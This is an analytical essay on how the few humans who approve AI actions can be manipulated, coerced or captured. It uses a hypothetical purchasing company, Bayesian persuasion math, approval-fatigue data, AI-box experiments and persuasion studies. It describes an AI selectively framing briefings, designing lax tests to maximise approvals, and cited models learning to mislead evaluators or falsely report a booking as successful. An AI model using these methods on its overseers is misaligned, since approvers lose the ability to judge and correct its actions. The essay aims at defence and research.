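# Manipulation, coercion and capture of the few humans who approve AI actions

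## Why a few human approvers become a target

Human approval is a common control on artificial intelligence. The *supervised AI* proposes an action, and a person, the *approver*, must consent before it goes ahead. The *approval gate* is the point where the action waits for that decision. The control works only if the approver consents because they have judged the action acceptable. People who want a particular action approved have many ways to get consent, and banks, intelligence services and nuclear forces were dealing with these methods long before anyone supervised an AI system.

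A hypothetical company buys supplies for hospitals. Its AI system finds suppliers, negotiates prices, drafts contracts and pays invoices. The head of purchasing and the financial controller must both sign any contract above $100,000. This is a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part before a sensitive action can happen. Before the company adopted the AI system, twelve employees prepared forty such contracts a year. The company has since let those employees go and taken on many more hospitals. The same two approvers now sign a thousand such contracts a year, about four every working day.

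Those proportions are plausible. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo*, one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model made by Anthropic, to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. No hospital depended on that demonstration, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also credits the new models with helping the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

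Company rules create approvers too. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes a change to Anthropic's usage policy, in force from November 2026, under which customers who use Claude for high-risk health, legal or financial purposes must keep a human with authority to review and change its recommendations. Approvers differ from people who only watch an AI system and can halt it, because an action needs the approver's consent but goes ahead if a watcher does nothing.

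### The four steps of an approval gate

Each contract in the example passes through a request, a briefing, a decision and an execution. Only the decision belongs to the approvers.

The *request* puts an action before the approvers. Something has to sort the actions that need consent from those that don't, and in the hospital company the AI system does this. If it files a contract under the wrong heading, the approvers never see the contract and can't refuse it. A manager who controls the $100,000 threshold can also keep contracts from the approvers by raising it.

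The approvers read a briefing instead of the full file. It contains a summary, a price comparison and notes on risk. The supervised AI writes it, largely from documents that suppliers send in, so a supplier can influence the briefing without meeting the approvers. Both approvers read the same briefing, so if it misleads one, it will probably mislead the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which here means one event that compromises several approvers at once.

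At the *decision* an attacker has to deal with the approvers themselves, by argument, money or threats, or else by taking an approver's place.

*Execution* is what happens after the signatures, and it ought to match what the approvers signed. If the supplier's bank account number changes between signature and payment, the money is lost even though both approvers did their job properly. This can mostly be fixed by technical means, by tying the approval to the exact text of the contract and having the payment system check it. Good engineering can make the request and the execution quite hard to attack, but it does much less to protect the two steps in between, where a person reads something and decides. Securing the request and the execution therefore probably pushes attackers towards the approvers.

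### Who attacks, and what an attack changes

Outsiders, such as thieves, competitors and foreign states, have no legitimate access and must first find out who the approvers are. An *insider* has legitimate access and uses it for an outside party or against the organisation. Insiders know who signs what, who is in debt and who doesn't read documents in full. They can be junior clerks or the approvers' own superiors, who already have the power to give approvers instructions and end their careers.

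Unlike the other two, the supervised AI drafts the requests, writes the briefings and deals with the approvers all day. It counts as an attacker whenever its outputs tend to win consent that a well-informed approver would refuse, even if it has no plan to do so. If developers tune a system on how many of its proposals pass, they reward accurate briefings but also anything else that wins approval.

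The methods are easier to compare when sorted by what they change in the approver, because the defences depend on that.

Some attacks mislead the approver with selective information, forged evidence or skilful argument. The approver still decides honestly, and better information would correct the decision.

Other methods change what the approver wants, including bribes, job offers, ideological recruitment and dependence on a client's fees. Flattery works partly on wants and partly on beliefs. Its AI form is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. An approver who enjoys hearing that her judgement is excellent has less reason to check it. When such influence lasts, the result is *capture*, in which an approver decides for someone else's benefit, knowingly or not.

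*Coercion* means obtaining consent by threatening harm to the approver or someone they care about. The crudest form is the wrench attack, in which criminals use force or threats to make someone hand over their cryptocurrency. Governments have quieter means, such as prosecution. A coerced approver may already know that the contract is bad, so better briefings don't help. A way to signal for rescue might help, such as a duress code, which is a credential that appears to work normally but silently alerts others that its user is being coerced.

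In the remaining cases, someone else makes the decision in the approver's name, using her stolen credentials or imitating her voice to the person who releases the money. Impersonation can also be one of the attacks on belief. A caller who poses as the approver's boss leaves the decision with her but deceives her about who is asking. She can defend herself against that call by ringing her boss back, but not against a call made in her own name that she never hears about.

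### The attacker's calculation

For an attacker who weighs gains against costs, an attack on an approver pays when

q × V > C

where q is the chance of success, V is the value of the approval to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attempt, including expected punishment.

Suppose a supplier to the hospital company bids on one contract in twenty and wants to overcharge by $50,000 on each. If it captures both approvers, whose signatures are required, it can overcharge on every contract it bids for that year. It has a one in ten chance of succeeding. The attempt costs $15,000 in money and effort. It also carries a 5 per cent chance of a penalty that the supplier would pay $500,000 to avoid, which adds $25,000 to the expected cost.

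| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the two approvers sign in a year | 40 | 1,000 |
| Contracts the supplier bids on | 2 | 50 |
| V | $100,000 | $2,500,000 |
| q | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| q × V | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| C | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Before automation, the supplier would lose $30,000 on average by trying, but afterwards it would gain $210,000. It breaks even when V equals C divided by q, which is $400,000, or eight overpriced contracts. V reaches that level when the approvers sign 160 contracts a year, only four times the old number.

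V rises because the same people approve more decisions. C stays the same because a controller's salary, mortgage and children do not change, and the sum that would tempt her or the threat that would frighten her has little to do with how many contracts she reviews.

C may not stay flat as assumed, because fifty overpriced contracts leave more traces than two, so the expected punishment should rise. In this example it would have to rise more than ninefold to make the attack unprofitable again, and a cautious supplier could overcharge on just ten contracts and still come out ahead at the old cost. A better objection is that the company can raise C itself. It has more at stake than before, and protecting two people is cheaper than protecting a department. But someone has to notice that V has risen and spend the money, and the rise is easy to miss because the approvers' job titles will not have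 changed.

The inequality is also only a necessary condition, because an attacker who could break into the payment system more cheaply would do that instead. The value of q depends on the voting rule. Under k-of-n approval, at least k of n approvers must consent, and the hospital company requires 2 of 2. Once the head of purchasing is willing to sign, the controller becomes the pivotal approver, whose single vote changes the outcome.

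Expected punishment deters a local supplier much more than it deters an intelligence service or a criminal in a country that won't extradite. For a supervised AI, the nearest equivalents to punishment are retraining, tighter restrictions and withdrawal from use, but it's unclear when, if ever, these would deter it.

### Fewer people left to refuse

The example held q fixed, which makes the automated company look safer than it is. The twelve employees who used to prepare the contracts could not formally veto them, but a buyer who knew the usual price of surgical gloves could ask why this supplier charged double. If the head of purchasing dismissed her question, she could go to the board or the police.

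*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, makes the same argument about heads of state, generals and the chiefs of AI companies. Today even dictators have to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The report cites soldiers who would not take part in coups, corporate whistleblowers, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, so refusal doesn't always stop an order, but in this case it made the order notorious. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace such people with systems loyal to one person or a small group, which would remove this check on the leader's power.

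Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the military, and they don't claim that the systems will be slavishly loyal by default. But they worry that leaders have reasons to push for loyalty instead, that nobody can easily specify what an AI system should do when law, instructions and morality conflict, and that crises cut scrutiny short. In one of their scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal instructions that an engineer might have refused.

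These arguments rest on history and incentives rather than measurement, and the coup scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. The purchasing case only requires an AI system that raises no objection, even if it has no loyalty to the crooked supplier. Suppose each of the twelve employees had a one-in-ten chance of spotting the scheme and objecting effectively. The chance that all twelve stayed silent would be 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28 per cent. If the original q of 0.1 included the risk of an employee objecting, removing that risk raises q to about 0.35 and the supplier's expected gain from $250,000 to nearly $900,000.

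Real colleagues are less independent than this because they take cues from one another, so the true effect is probably smaller. An AI system could also object, and it might compare every price with the market more diligently than any buyer did. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so a thousand copies provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of refusal. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems by default have much less context than humans and are easier to fool. Even if an AI system does object, its warning goes to the two people whom the supplier has captured, unless the company has arranged otherwise.

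### Sign-off at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies also have approval gates, but most are one level above the hospital company's, with approvers deciding about whole models and the safeguards around them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders who review whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Its members do not give final approval, but they are still worth targeting because they brief the leaders who do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, when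 it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's approval process closely resembles the hospital company's. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

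The two approvers work under some observation. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promises that a board member will be among the recipients of any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those employees can't block a decision, but they can object to it, as the twelve buyers could, for as long as the company employs them.

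The supervised AI already contributes to the briefing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains a section entitled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Approvers can easily discount a review that appears under the model's own name. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a harder case, in which AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may have manipulated key evidence. The judgement is also becoming more subjective. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming more difficult and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. When a determination is subjective, an approver's wants and fears can influence it more, and corruption is harder to prove, which lowers the expected punishment in C.

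Anthropic has at different times widened and narrowed the protection it proposes against insiders. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans to require a justification and an employee's approval each time someone sought access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand. In its 2026 policy it recommends that developers of AI able to automate research guard against well-resourced outsiders and also restrict their own employees, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone.

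## What approvers are shown and how closely they read it

Suppose the hospital company's AI system proposes a three-year contract for surgical gloves. According to its briefing, the price is 4 per cent below last year's, the supplier has delivered on time for twelve months, and two other bidders asked for more. All of this is true. The briefing omits that glove prices have fallen 15 per cent across the market, that the supplier missed six deliveries the year before that, and that a cheaper bidder withdrew because it couldn't meet the deadline the system had set.

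The recommendation to sign is at the top of the document, and the clause that lets the supplier raise its price in the second year is on page six. That order favours a signature, because people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the biases that weaken human oversight. The approvers' form notes that stocks run out in March and lets them sign or reject the contract, but doesn't offer a one-year alternative.

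A briefing can steer an approver even when every sentence in it is accurate. The AI system can also steer the approver earlier, through its choice of what to find out. If it collects references only from customers the supplier nominates, it can report every reply in full and still mislead the approver.

### How much a truthful sender can gain

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the limits of this kind of influence. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, but he still wins convictions that she would not have given without his evidence. The example's numbers apply directly to an approval gate.

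In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes 100 actions, 30 safe and 70 unsafe. The approver knows these proportions but can't tell which actions are which. She approves an action if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, so without further information she refuses everything. The AI system (the sender) gains from every approval, whether the action is safe or unsafe. It picks a test, tells the approver exactly how the test works, and reports every result truthfully.

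With a perfect test, the approver would consent to the 30 safe actions. The sender does better with a lax test, which all 30 safe actions pass along with 30 of the unsafe ones, or three sevenths. It recommends whatever passes. By Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a belief, the chance that a recommended action is safe is

P(safe | recommended) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

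The approver therefore consents to all 60 recommended actions, half of which are unsafe, and refuses the other 40, which are certainly unsafe. The test cannot be any laxer, because if it passed 40 unsafe actions instead of 30, only 43 per cent of the recommended actions would be safe and she would refuse them all.

Knowing the reporting rule doesn't help her, because each consent is reasonable given what she knows. Under Bayes' rule, her beliefs only have to average out to the 30 per cent she started with, and they do, with 60 actions at 50 per cent and 40 at zero. The lax test concentrates the bad news in the 40 actions, which she would have refused anyway, and leaves the other 60 just good enough to approve. She also gains no accuracy from the test, since she decides correctly on 70 actions out of 100 (30 safe ones approved, 40 unsafe ones refused), the same number as if she had refused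 everything unread.

A threshold of 50 per cent implies that approving an unsafe action is exactly as bad as refusing a safe one, and few organisations would accept that for dangerous actions. If the prior probability that an action is safe is p and the approver has a higher threshold t, the sender can get at most a share p/t of the actions approved.

| Approver's threshold | Actions approved, out of 100 | Unsafe actions among them |
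|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | about 33 | about 3 |
| 99% | about 30 | fewer than 1 |

Robertson extended the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge and found that persuasion becomes less effective. His result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse she is. A sender who guesses an approver's threshold slightly too low can lose every approval, so uncertainty about the threshold should make the sender more cautious.

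However, an approver who announces a high threshold may find it hard to keep. If she thinks a 50 per cent chance of safety is enough, she has no reason to refuse an action with that chance once it is in front of her. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if she could commit in advance to refusing anything short of certainty, the sender could do no better than disclose everything. A written company rule can commit her in this way. Most contracts can't reasonably be held to a standard of certainty, but a rule can require three current market prices before she signs.

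### What the example assumes

The strongest assumption is commitment, which means that the sender fixes its test before seeing the results and can't hide or alter them afterwards. Human lobbyists often can't be relied on for that. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as it would under any other rules of communication, so 60 approvals is the most any sender can get when the approver reasons correctly. An AI model may come closer to commitment than a person does, because its developer can run a fixed version on thousands of test cases and measure how often it recommends unsafe actions.

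The approver must also share the sender's estimate of 30 per cent and follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. If the approver doesn't follow Bayes' rule, the damage can be far greater than if she only starts from a different estimate. For example, if she takes "recommended" to mean "safe", the sender can recommend all 100 actions and she will approve them.

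The example also gives the approver no information of her own. Because exactly 50 per cent of the recommended actions are safe, even a little extra information would make her better off, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note. Suppose the company hires an inspector who catches half of all unsafe actions and never flags a safe one. If the sender keeps its old test, the inspector removes 15 of the 30 unsafe actions that the sender recommended. The approver then consents to 45 actions, a third of them unsafe.

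However, a sender that knows about the inspector can relax its test until 60 of the 70 unsafe actions pass. The inspector catches 30 of those and misses the other 30, so an action that passes both checks is again 50 per cent likely to be safe. The approver is back to approving 60 actions, but now also pays for an inspector.

The inspector limits such a sender only if he catches more than four sevenths of the unsafe actions. If he catches 90 per cent, about seven unsafe actions get through even if the sender recommends everything. A weaker check still helps against a sender that doesn't know about it or can't adapt. Inspection doesn't work if the inspector relies on documents the AI system selected.

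### How closely people read

The approver in the example considers every recommendation and remembers how much weight it deserves. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, suggest that many real approvers don't. In manual mode, the tool asks users for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

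A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably routine. If 30 requests in 1,000 deserve refusal, a perfectly careful approver approves 97 per cent. An approver who refuses 30 at random, without reading any, also approves 97 per cent, but lets through about 29 of the 30 bad ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which requests were bad.

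Anthropic arranged a controlled study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

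These numbers come from a company explaining why it was about to make auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment could break. Part of the decline over a session may also reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even with a large allowance for these problems, a catch rate below one in seven for a clearly dangerous command is poor.

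The same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that people who approve single commands with little scrutiny do reject larger proposals. The hospital company's approvers see about four contracts a day, so their work is more like reviewing plans than approving commands, and they may read more carefully than the 13.6 per cent suggests. The company would probably lose that advantage if it split each contract into fifty small permissions.

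Approvers can trust a plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable account of what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### How oversight wears down the overseer

Both habits resemble *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Researchers studied it in older automation long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues review it alongside complacency, in which people watch a usually reliable system less closely. They report that users take fluent prose or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and that experts also rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their speciality.

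The central claim of a position paper published in August is that overseeing AI agents degrades the abilities that overseers need. It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A hospital company's head of purchasing, for example, may know the price of gloves because she once negotiated it. Five years after the company automates purchasing, her knowledge is out of date, and the company no longer employs the buyers who might have succeeded her.

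The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on automation, but for AI agents they rely partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on results they call early or initial. One of these results is that people who used a language model to write essays had weaker brain connectivity, which does not show that a financial controller will miss a bad contract.

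They also answer critics who expect people to adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a plan with many steps is already running. This is a good answer for programming tools but a weaker one for a contract that can wait a few days for approval. They respond to the suggestion that better explanations would solve the problem by arguing that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can itself be wrong or anchor the user's judgement.

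Several of their proposals would help an organisation tell careful approval from careless. It can check whether an approver spends longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, and whether she asks for more information when the stakes are higher. It can plant known errors and count how many she catches, as Anthropic's vendor did. An approver can also write down her own view before she sees the recommendation, which counters anchoring and leaves a record. She can keep up her skills by regularly doing some of the underlying work without AI.

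Mitchell and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people can game it. An approver who knows that the company times her can leave the document open without reading it. Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, provided that she can't recognise the errors as planted.

### When approvals become training data

Careless approvals do more harm if developers use them to train the next version of an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired approvers accept confident, simple summaries, training reinforces such summaries, and the summaries make approvers even less likely to read closely. Two studies from 2024 tested parts of this idea on models far weaker than today's.

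Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the main model to get high scores from it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. The researchers rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests.

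Training raised evaluators' approval rates by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. For an approval gate, the most important figures are the shares of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
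| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that favoured a wrong answer, and wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the ones people thought to run.

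Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary training produces such models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage. The main model was given so little of it that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases it could not have worked out the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. They then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer raised its reward at the expense of correctness.

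Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or the version with a reward model built for the task, and they examined the programming task only briefly. They found that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that task too. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how much this incentive affects models in standard training.

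The measurements of the evaluators still describe those particular models. The flaw in the setup is that the reward model scores arguments without seeing the passage, which puts it in much the same position as an approver who reads briefings without seeing the file. If a developer rewards an AI system for getting the approver's consent, and she can't check the facts, the system has little incentive to get them right.

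In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.

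The researchers then set up a therapy setting in which most users responded well to sound advice and only a few to encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Adding safety training did little to remove the behaviour. Filtering the training data with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

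No real person took part, and the susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, making them easier to identify than many real people. Williams and colleagues consider their simulated feedback plausible for certain minorities of users, but call the setup in which users ask about harmful behaviour unrealistic. Later evidence for the incentive to manipulate users is stronger than the evidence for targeting susceptible ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude in which users favourably rated exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Chandna and colleagues write that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

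A model trained on the decisions of the hospital company's two approvers would deal with the same two people every day, so it would not have to find a susceptible 2 per cent among strangers. If the controller checks prices closely but skims delivery terms, the training data will show that contracts with weak delivery terms pass. A developer can avoid this by keeping approvals out of the training data, or by auditing them against independent measures of oversight quality, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. The hospital company could start such an audit by comparing, six months after each signature, what it paid with what other buyers paid.

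## Whether a capable AI could talk a determined gatekeeper into consent

Suppose the financial controller has read a contract properly and refused it. The AI system that drafted the contract can still present new figures, answer her objections and raise the matter again next week. Her careful reading protects the company only if she holds to her decision while the system argues with her.

People who write about AI risk have argued over an extreme form of this problem for more than twenty years. One proposed safeguard was to keep a very capable AI on sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with one person, the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would release it only once convinced that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, answered that an AI much cleverer than a human would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. In 2002 he began playing the AI against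 people who were sure they would refuse.

### The AI-box experiments

Each game is a private text conversation, at least two hours long, between one person playing the AI and another playing the gatekeeper. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player can lie, threaten and make promises inside the story, but can't offer or threaten anything in real life. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper can argue well, argue badly or simply refuse, and can drop out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up. If the gatekeeper asks to test the imaginary AI, the AI player decides what the test finds.

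In March 2002 Yudkowsky, playing the AI, promised Nathan Russell $10 if Russell kept the AI in, and in July he promised David McFadzean $20. Both let him out. He wrote down the full rules only afterwards, but says he followed the AI player's half of them in both games. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he later played three more games, for stakes of up to $5,000, and lost two, which left him with three wins in five games.

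Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeepers, because the rules let players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky (2002) defended this rule in a mailing-list message that July, arguing that people who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them and go on believing they were safe.

Other people have since won as the AI, but not often. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* describes two wins by Tuxedage in 2013, one in each role. The win as the AI was against SoundLogic, who paid Tuxedage $20 to play and $40 more for winning. Later that year Tuxedage lost two games as the AI, one of which had $750 on offer for a win and ran for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic reported a win as the AI in 2015. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*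 is a gatekeeper's account of losing a later game. Tuxedage thinks that gatekeepers should win by default and calls the exceptions statistical anomalies.

Yudkowsky's policy in the AI-box games was to play only people who recommended boxing as a safeguard and could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. If the players reported honestly, some of these people then released a human playing the AI. An approver's assurance that nobody could persuade her is therefore poor evidence that nobody could.

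The games are weak evidence of how often persuasion works. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They were not a random sample, because the players had volunteered to spend an evening arguing about a subject that fascinated them. SoundLogic played partly out of curiosity about the arguments. Curiosity or a wish to make a point about AI risk can easily outweigh a $10 reward for refusing. Yudkowsky's two losses came when the stakes were much higher, which fits this explanation, although two games can't confirm it.

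The role-play also matters, because Tuxedage relied on emotional trickery and on immersing the gatekeeper in the story until they lost their sense of reality. That seems easier to do in a two-hour drama about an imprisoned AI than in a discussion of surgical gloves. However, a real AI system would have more than two hours, and it could deceive an approver in ways the game's rules exclude. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

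After Tuxedage's win, readers asked SoundLogic whether releasing the AI still seemed right. SoundLogic thought about it a fair bit and said it didn't, describing being persuaded as a phase that had lasted quite a while rather than a momentary lapse. An approver who signs off on a payment during such a phase may regret it within days, but the money will already have gone out unless the company makes her wait and confirm.

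### Persuasion measured on large samples

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on enough people to give reliable averages, though these people were easier to persuade than a determined gatekeeper. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling the models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than giving them no strategy.

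Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making as many claims as possible. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

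Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments used ten British policy questions, and these conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

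| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them argue against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

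The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

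The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. In the 2025 study, by contrast, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month.

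Quiz questions are closer to the approver's decision than political opinions are, because they have agreed right answers, and a bad contract is bad whatever the approver thinks of it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people were paid for correct answers to ten two-option questions. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion, to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

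People who took the quiz alone answered 70 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when human persuaders argued for the wrong answer, and to 55 per cent when Claude did. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82 per cent, so a company that stopped its approvers from listening to the AI system would also lose the benefit of the system's correct advice.

AI does not always persuade better than people. In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found that context explained much of the variation in their results. Researchers disagree about why AI persuades better when it does. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to emphatic words such as "absolutely", but in the 2026 experiments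 the AI used fewer of these than people did and still won.

### From paid volunteers to a trained approver

A shift of 13 points is small for someone firmly opposed. Suppose the controller scores each contract from 0 to 100 and signs at 75. If AI persuasion moved her score as much as it moved political opinions, she would still refuse a contract she first rated 40, which would rise to 53, but she would sign one she first rated 65, which would rise to 78. If the contracts she sees were spread evenly along her scale, a 13-point shift would bring 13 in 100 up to the signing threshold, or 130 a year. Most real contracts probably aren't that close to the threshold, but an AI system that can predict her scores could argue only for those that are.

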